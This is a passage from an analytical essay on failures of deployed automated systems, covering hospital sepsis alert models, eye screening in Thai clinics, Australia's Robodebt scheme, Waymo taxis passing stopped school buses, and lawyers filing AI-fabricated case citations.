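The 38% is not directly comparable with Epic's 12%, because the clinicians who received the TREWS alerts decided whether they were right. Using their own retrospective definition, the researchers counted 9,805 sepsis cases. If TREWS caught 82% of those, about 8,040 of its 31,591 alerts were true, or roughly a quarter. That is still about twice the figure for Epic's first version, even though sepsis was rarer among these patients, which makes a high proportion of true alerts harder to reach.

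Suchi Saria, one of the researchers, founded Bayesian Health, which sells the commercial successor to TREWS. Cleveland Clinic (2025) reports that at one hospital this product gave a tenth as many false alerts as the older rule-based tools and identified 46% more cases. These are pilot figures from a press release, but they compare the old and new tools at the same hospital.

### Did quick responses save lives?

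The best-known result for TREWS comes from a study by Roy Adams and colleagues at Johns Hopkins of 6,877 patients with sepsis at the five hospitals. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a later review, reports that adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. That is a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies death rates of about 14.3% with confirmation within three hours and 17.6% without it.

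All these patients had the alert. The study compares quick responses with slow ones and has no group of hospitals without TREWS. No one assigned clinicians to respond quickly or slowly, so the two groups of patients may have differed from the start.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that typical sepsis, with fever and low blood pressure, kills 10% of patients, that atypical sepsis kills 20%, and that the speed of the response makes no difference at all. Doctors recognise the typical cases faster, so these make up 60% of the quick-response group but only 25% of the slow one. The death rates are then

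$$0.60 \times 10\% + 0.40 \times 20\% = 14\%$$

$$0.25 \times 10\% + 0.75 \times 20\% = 17.5\%$$

which is almost exactly the reported difference, with no benefit from responding.

A doctor who opens alerts promptly may also examine patients more often and chase up late test results. A ward with too few nurses will be slow to do everything, including answering alerts. But prompt responses could also be linked to more deaths, because doctors tend to go first to the sickest patients, who are more likely to die whatever anyone does.

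The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, so only a large remaining difference could explain the whole result. In *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, Adams told Freethink that factors such as overstretched teams had little influence on how clinicians responded. There is also a plausible mechanism, since patients whose alerts clinicians assessed promptly received antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner, and earlier antibiotics are known to help in sepsis. Some real benefit seems likely, but its size is unknown.

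Later accounts omit this caution. Mirugwe calls the study a trial that "showed reduced sepsis mortality". The US Food and Drug Administration cleared Bayesian Health's product in May 2026. The company's announcement of the clearance, which Health IT Outcomes published as *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, stated that patients are 18% less likely to die when clinicians act on the product's alerts in time.

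*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial of sepsis alerts in Thailand, in which 68% of patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% of those given standard care. Only three of the 11 studies in the review looked beyond accuracy to what happened in the clinic.

### Sepsis Watch

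Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch is probably the clearest case of co-design among the three systems. According to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, clinicians, administrators and data scientists worked out during the model's development how staff would act on its scores. They built a separate web application that displays emergency patients, and the model updates each patient's risk every hour.

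Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, describe how Duke put Sepsis Watch into use. During a six-month pilot, the system ran more than 99% of the time and identified about seven high-risk patients a day. A later review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, credits it with better treatment, but the review's figures, such as 62% of patients getting antibiotics within three hours, come from before Sepsis Watch started, and it gives no later figures to compare them with.

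Duke's definition of sepsis is also much broader. Under it, over 20% of adults admitted through its emergency department develop sepsis, compared with 7% of the hospital stays in the first Michigan study and 2% of the visits in the TREWS study. A system with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would be right in about 67% of its alerts if 20% of patients had sepsis, but in only about 14% if 2% did. If a hospital compared the two products by their share of correct alerts, the result would therefore reflect differences in definitions and patients.

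Mirugwe argues that clinical co-design was probably a major reason TREWS got better results than the first version of Epic's model. He acknowledges other differences, including the training data, the definition of sepsis and the support each hospital gave. Comparing two products that differ in at least four ways can't show which difference mattered. A better definition of sepsis alone might account for much of the gap, given how much Epic's model improved after Epic changed its definition.

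Epic's products can also do well when a hospital organises its staff around them. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) reports on a hospital system that connected another Epic score, for general patient deterioration, directly to its emergency response team. Deaths were lower afterwards, and nobody had to redesign the score. The task is different, though, and the evidence is again an association.

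### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and cause blindness if untreated. In Thailand, nurses screen for this damage by photographing patients' eyes and sending the images to specialists. Google developed a model to grade the photographs on the spot, and *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested it on 25,326 images from the national programme, all of them "gradable", or clear enough to assess.

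Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, then watched nurses use the system and interviewed them in 11 clinics. The clinics needed the help because nurses varied in how well they could read the photographs, but conditions there differed from those of the test.

| Problem | Where it arose | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
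| Poor lighting spoiled photographs | Environment, and a camera that needs a dim room (hardware) | Nurses can take a clear picture |
| The software rejected unclear images | Algorithm, and test data without such images | Every image is gradable |
| Slow networks delayed results | Environment | Images upload while the patient waits |

Rejecting unclear images is a sensible safeguard, because a confident wrong answer could lead to someone losing their sight. It would rarely matter in a dark room with a good camera, but in a bright clinic it affected many patients, who then faced a referral only because their photographs were poor. The engineers could have relaxed the image standard, but then the model would have been grading images unlike those it had passed its test on. Blinds or a spare room might have been a better fix, and someone visiting a clinic could have suggested this before the software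 was written.

A larger Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, reported 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients. Regional specialists checked every image, which protects patients from a wrong grade but doesn't solve problems with lighting or networks. The system referred 31.5% of patients, including those with ungradable images. Recruitment began in December 2018, well before Beede and colleagues published, so the high accuracy isn't evidence that their findings had improved the system.

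The camera problem has since occurred elsewhere. Mirugwe cites a retinopathy tool whose sensitivity was 87% in validation but only 60 to 80% in public clinics in northern India, where its specificity fell as low as 14%. This was partly because routine screening there used cameras that work without pupil-widening drops and produce poorer images.

### Rare failures, drift and later repairs

A test on stored data would have revealed none of these problems, and a trial might have missed some of them too, because trial clinics often get extra equipment and support. Observing systems in use also covers far more patients. The AI Consult trial was too small to detect rare harms, but a harm affecting one patient in 5,000 would have occurred about 45 times in the visits that Wong and colleagues studied. Someone would still have to recognise that the software caused it, and their study didn't examine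 deaths.

Monitoring a system for years can also reveal drift, a gradual change in how well it works. The first version of Epic's sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A model could therefore become less accurate after a hospital opened a cancer ward, even if its code stayed the same. Drift is hard to measure once staff act on the alerts. If an alert leads staff to give antibiotics early enough to prevent organ failure, the patient never meets the definition of sepsis, and the alert is recorded as false.

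These products aren't clear examples of either good early design or bad late repair. After listening to clinicians, TREWS's developers changed when it sends alerts, and Epic rebuilt its model after years of use. The drawback of late repair is easier to see, because hospitals relied on Epic's first version for about four years before a replacement existed, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it in August 2025, by the company's own count.

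## Legal failures in deployed systems

Epic got its first definition of sepsis wrong, but doctors disagree about how to define it. Some legal rules leave far less room for argument, and systems break them anyway. Three well-documented examples are an Australian welfare scheme, a fleet of driverless taxis, and the chatbots that lawyers use to draft court documents. In all three, people knew the rule before the system broke it. The questions are why their knowledge didn't constrain the system and whether anyone fixed the problem afterwards.

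### Robodebt's arithmetic

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government demanded that hundreds of thousands of people repay welfare benefits, often when they owed nothing. The scheme, known as Robodebt, took more than A$750 million from nearly 400,000 people, according to SBS, an Australian broadcaster. Its program compared two sets of records and did some division, without using machine learning.

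People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each payment on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office's figure covered the whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the scheme spread the yearly figure evenly over the fortnights, compared the result with what the person had reported, and invited the person to explain any gap. Anyone who failed to disprove the gap received a demand for repayment.

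Suppose a woman earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefits, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 a fortnight. These rates are invented, but the method is Robodebt's. Her average income is

$$\frac{13 \times 2{,}000}{26} = 1{,}000 \text{ dollars a fortnight}$$

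so the program treats her as having hidden $1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. Her supposed overpayment is

$$0.5 \times (1{,}000 - 150) = 425 \text{ dollars a fortnight}$$

which comes to $5,525 over the 13 fortnights. She owes nothing.

The calculation wrongly assumes that people earn the same amount all year, though its figures and arithmetic are correct. That assumption is least likely to be true of people who move on and off benefits. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, told ANU Reporter that governments had amended the law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage people on benefits to take part-time and casual work. The assumption therefore failed for people who took the kind of work the law encouraged.

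A better algorithm would not have helped. A second woman who actually earned $1,000 every fortnight and hid it while claiming benefits would have the same yearly total and the same reports as the first woman, but she would owe the full $5,525. Only dated payslips or bank records could tell the two cases apart. The kidney-dose software needed dates for the same reason.

Officials had used averaging before Robodebt. The 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the scheme, as summarised by the Australian legal magazine LSJ, found that they had done so "relatively seldom, usually by agreement with the recipient", and alongside other information that made the answer more reliable. Robodebt used the same formula without those conditions, and by late 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week.

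### The lawyers who said no

The Department of Human Services designed Robodebt in consultation with the Department of Social Services. According to LSJ, Social Services received legal advice in November 2014 that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation". That was four months before Cabinet's spending committee approved the plan in March 2015.

The Royal Commission found no evidence that the second department passed on the advice at the time. But its officials told the first department in January and February 2015 that the law would need to change, and a paper signed by the responsible minister that February mentioned that this might be necessary. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in 2026 that a senior official in the first department had intentionally misled officers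 of the second while the proposal was being prepared.

Later checks also failed. Public criticism grew in late 2016, and in January 2017 the department paused the scheme to fix problems with people's experience of it, but kept the averaging. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, then investigated Robodebt and concluded in April 2017 that it was operating lawfully. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a second official had intentionally misled that investigation. The second department had also obtained new legal advice supporting the scheme. The Royal Commission found that this advice was wrong and resulted from pressure on the lawyer who wrote it.

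Meanwhile, people were challenging their debts before a tribunal, which ruled explicitly in March 2017 that the averaging was unlawful. Neither department had a system for noticing such rulings and acting on them, so the scheme continued until September 2019, when the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the method broke the law.

The repair was simple, as the government stopped raising debts from averages alone, but undoing the damage has been much slower. In 2020 the government agreed to repay $751 million with $112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021) reports that the judge who approved the wider settlement described financial hardship, distress and some suicides. After the Royal Commission's findings, the claimants appealed for more. The Federal Court approved a second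 settlement of $548.5 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Of this, $475 million is compensation for about 125,000 people, or $3,800 each on average. The new payments are expected to start at the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. The scheme was supposed to collect about $1 billion, but the Deniliquin Pastoral Times puts its total cost to the government at over $2.4 billion.

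Lawyers gave correct advice early in Robodebt, a scheme often cited as a reason to involve lawyers early, but they had no power to make that advice a condition of going ahead. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) addressed this in several of its 57 recommendations. It recommended that every new proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that any legal advice on that point go with it to Cabinet. It also recommended that departments record the assumptions behind such schemes, consult frontline staff during design, and publish the rules their automated systems apply so that independent experts can examine them. These arrangements make warnings harder to lose, though a lawyer under enough pressure could still write the advice a department wants.

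Most of this applies to machine learning too, since the decisive mistakes came before the system was switched on. But machine learning would make such mistakes harder to find. A reader with a calculator can find Robodebt's error in a minute. If the department had instead trained a model on its past debt decisions, the model might have learned the same assumption, and nobody could have pointed to the line that contained it.

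### Driverless taxis and school buses

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, designed its cars to yield to stopped school buses. The Texas Transportation Code requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Other states have similar laws. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses and then drove on while the signals were still showing.

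The company explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The cars also had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. These features caused no trouble around stopped buses for a long time, until an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the update, a car waiting behind a bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and move off to clear the way.

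The rules to stay put for a school bus and to get out of its way are each sensible alone, but they clashed here. The accident theory behind system co-design predicts this kind of conflict. A program written in Catala would have stopped with an error because neither rule had priority. Waymo's fix in effect ranked the rules, so that staying put now takes priority.

The case also shows a weakness in the advice to settle requirements at the start. Waymo had the requirement from the start, but an update to another part of the software stopped the system from meeting it. A team can guard against this only by retesting the system against its old requirements before every release.

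| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The August update reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known case of the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an evaluation after an incident in Atlanta |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a bus that is loading pupils in Austin |
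| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo decided on the software change on 30 October and had installed it in every affected car 18 days later, without any garage visits. This repair came late, but it was much faster than an ordinary car recall. Waymo told the regulator that the fault had led to 12 citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers.

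### Why the violations continued

The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles, soon disagreed. It had documented 19 violations by late November. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's lawyer saying that five came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about the updates. By mid-January the total was 24, according to School Transportation News, which makes 14 violations before the letter and ten after it, in a period that included the winter holidays. Some of the ten may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but not all of them.

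The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the best documented case, which occurred on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus, as it should have, then sent a question to a human remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

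Based on the NTSB's preliminary account, this failure appears to differ from the one in the recall. The August fault was in how the software weighed two rules. In January the software yielded, but a human safeguard failed. Fixing the first fault could not prevent the second, although both would look the same to a child crossing the road. The law requires the car to stay stopped, and a system can break that rule in many ways, so an engineer who fixes only the failure that has already happened has met only part of the requirement.

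Five human drivers also passed that bus while it was stopped, so a system may be "better than human drivers" and still break the law fairly often. There is a decent argument for accepting some violations if driverless cars are safer overall, but that would be a different requirement from the one in the Texas code.

The district proposed a much simpler measure: keeping Waymo's cars off the roads while children were travelling to and from school. This would have removed the hazard, which safety engineers try to do before guarding against it. Waymo declined. In December it collected data on the district's buses, apparently to improve how its cars recognised the signals, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). The district could have arranged this data collection before the first taxi arrived in Austin, but it probably wouldn't have prevented the August fault, since those cars had recognised the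 buses and stopped.

In December, NHTSA sent Waymo a long list of questions in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The agency asked when the car or a remote assistant may decide to pass a stopped bus, whether the approach varies by location, and why Waymo believes it complies with each applicable law. Waymo's answers would amount to the argument that Zave and Jackson wanted developers to make before building anything, which is that a system that meets its specification will also meet its requirements.

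In November 2026 NHTSA opened its new query, which covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the fix. This is little evidence of whether the fix helped. If the cars passed 20 stopped buses in the two months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after it, most of the incidents would be later ones even though the rate had dropped from ten a month to three. The real totals are confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes, so outsiders can't calculate the actual rates.

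Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. If so, its later changes may have worked, although schools were closed for part of that time and violations are cited only if someone records them. NHTSA has not found that the fix failed, and the NTSB has not yet determined a cause. The evidence so far suggests that engineers could repair the particular fault within weeks but needed months more to get the cars to obey the law, and the cars may still not do so.

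Assistant Chief Pickford of the school district's police told the Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "The Waymos were not learning". Because the cars share software, one bad update gave more than 3,000 of them the same fault, and another update could remove it from all of them.

### False citations in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawsuit against an airline, a lawyer used ChatGPT and filed a document citing court decisions that didn't exist. In June 2023, a federal court in New York fined the lawyers $5,000. *AI Hallucination Cases*, the legal scholar Damien Charlotin's public database of such rulings, lists ten fabricated cases in that matter.

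The case was widely reported, but similar cases have kept occurring. By 9 June 2026, researchers had documented 1,598 court proceedings worldwide with AI-generated false content, 496 of them involving lawyers, according to American Legal Blogger. The *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), published by the legal software company Vaquill, counts the US decisions in Charlotin's database that involve a lawyer. There were 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. At that pace, 2026 would have about 465, more than double the 2025 total. Vaquill also found 1,492 US entries of all kinds on 12 October, so roughly four in ten involve lawyers. Most of the others presumably involve people representing themselves.

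Courts have fined, suspended and reprimanded lawyers, removed them from cases and referred them for discipline. According to American Legal Blogger, penalties in US courts totaled more than $145,000 in the first three months of 2026.

The rule in these cases was well known. Lawyers had a duty not to mislead a court, and so to check what goes into a filing, long before language models existed. But that duty binds the lawyer and sets no requirements for a chatbot. ChatGPT's developers had built it for general use, with a warning that it could be wrong. Anyone who used it for court documents was relying on the domain assumption that a lawyer would check every citation before filing.

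A tool for lawyers could have a requirement of its own, which is that each case it cites exists and supports the point it is cited for. The two halves differ a lot in difficulty:

| Question about a citation | What the tool can do | What the lawyer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Look it up in a court database and delete it if it isn't there | Make sure the final document went through the check |
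| Are the quoted words right? | Compare them with the published decision | Read what surrounds them |
| Does the case support the point? | Show the passage it relied on | Read the passage and decide |
| Is the decision still good law? | Flag later decisions that reverse or limit it | Judge whether they affect the argument |

The first check can be done with ordinary programming, and Charlotin has built an automatic reference checker. A firm that retrofitted one between its chatbot and its filings would remove nearly all fabricated citations like those in *Mata*, even if the lawyer was careless and the model was old. The third check is much harder, and even specialist legal research tools have failed it.

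Most of the official response has targeted lawyers rather than the AI systems. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders on the use of AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule requiring filings to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", which good lawyers already checked. Orders, courses and rules are procedural safeguards, which engineers rank last.

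Lawyers' duty to check the cases they cite is still worth keeping, but a better tool might make them less likely to fulfill it. If the software removes every invented case, the remaining errors will be subtle, and a lawyer who hasn't seen a fake citation for a year may stop reading the cases.

The count could be rising even if sanctions help, because far more lawyers use AI than in 2024, and judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for fakes. If use had tripled while rulings doubled, the average user would have become more careful. Charlotin's database covers only matters where a court addressed the false material in a decision, so it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed, fakes that lawyers caught before filing, and other AI use.

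### What the records can't settle

All three cases are unusually well documented. The Royal Commission gathered thousands of documents and heard public evidence, Austin's buses had cameras, and courts publish their decisions. These records let us trace a failure step by step and see, for example, that the legal advice on Robodebt existed and then disappeared from the proposal. A single case is enough to show that a failure can happen in a certain way.

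Known cases can't show how often deployed systems break legal rules. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars encountered, or how many court filings lawyers drafted with AI. NHTSA asked Waymo for the first number, but nobody has the second. A violation may also never become a case if there is no camera or opposing lawyer to catch it. This could happen in hospitals, where patients seldom learn which software was involved in a decision.

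Case reports are also a poor guide to whether early legal review works. Suppose lawyers object to an unlawful feature in 100 government proposals, and officials drop it from 95. Those 95 harm nobody, and nobody investigates them. One of the other five becomes a scandal, and investigators find that officials went ahead despite a warning from lawyers. A reader of their report could easily conclude that legal advice makes no difference, even though it worked for 95 of the 100 proposals. The real success rate is unknown.

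It is also unclear what Cabinet would have done with the 2014 advice. The lawyers objected that averaging did not fit the existing legislation, and ministers who wanted the savings could have asked Parliament to change it. If Parliament had agreed, the same $5,525 bill to the woman who lost her job would have been lawful.
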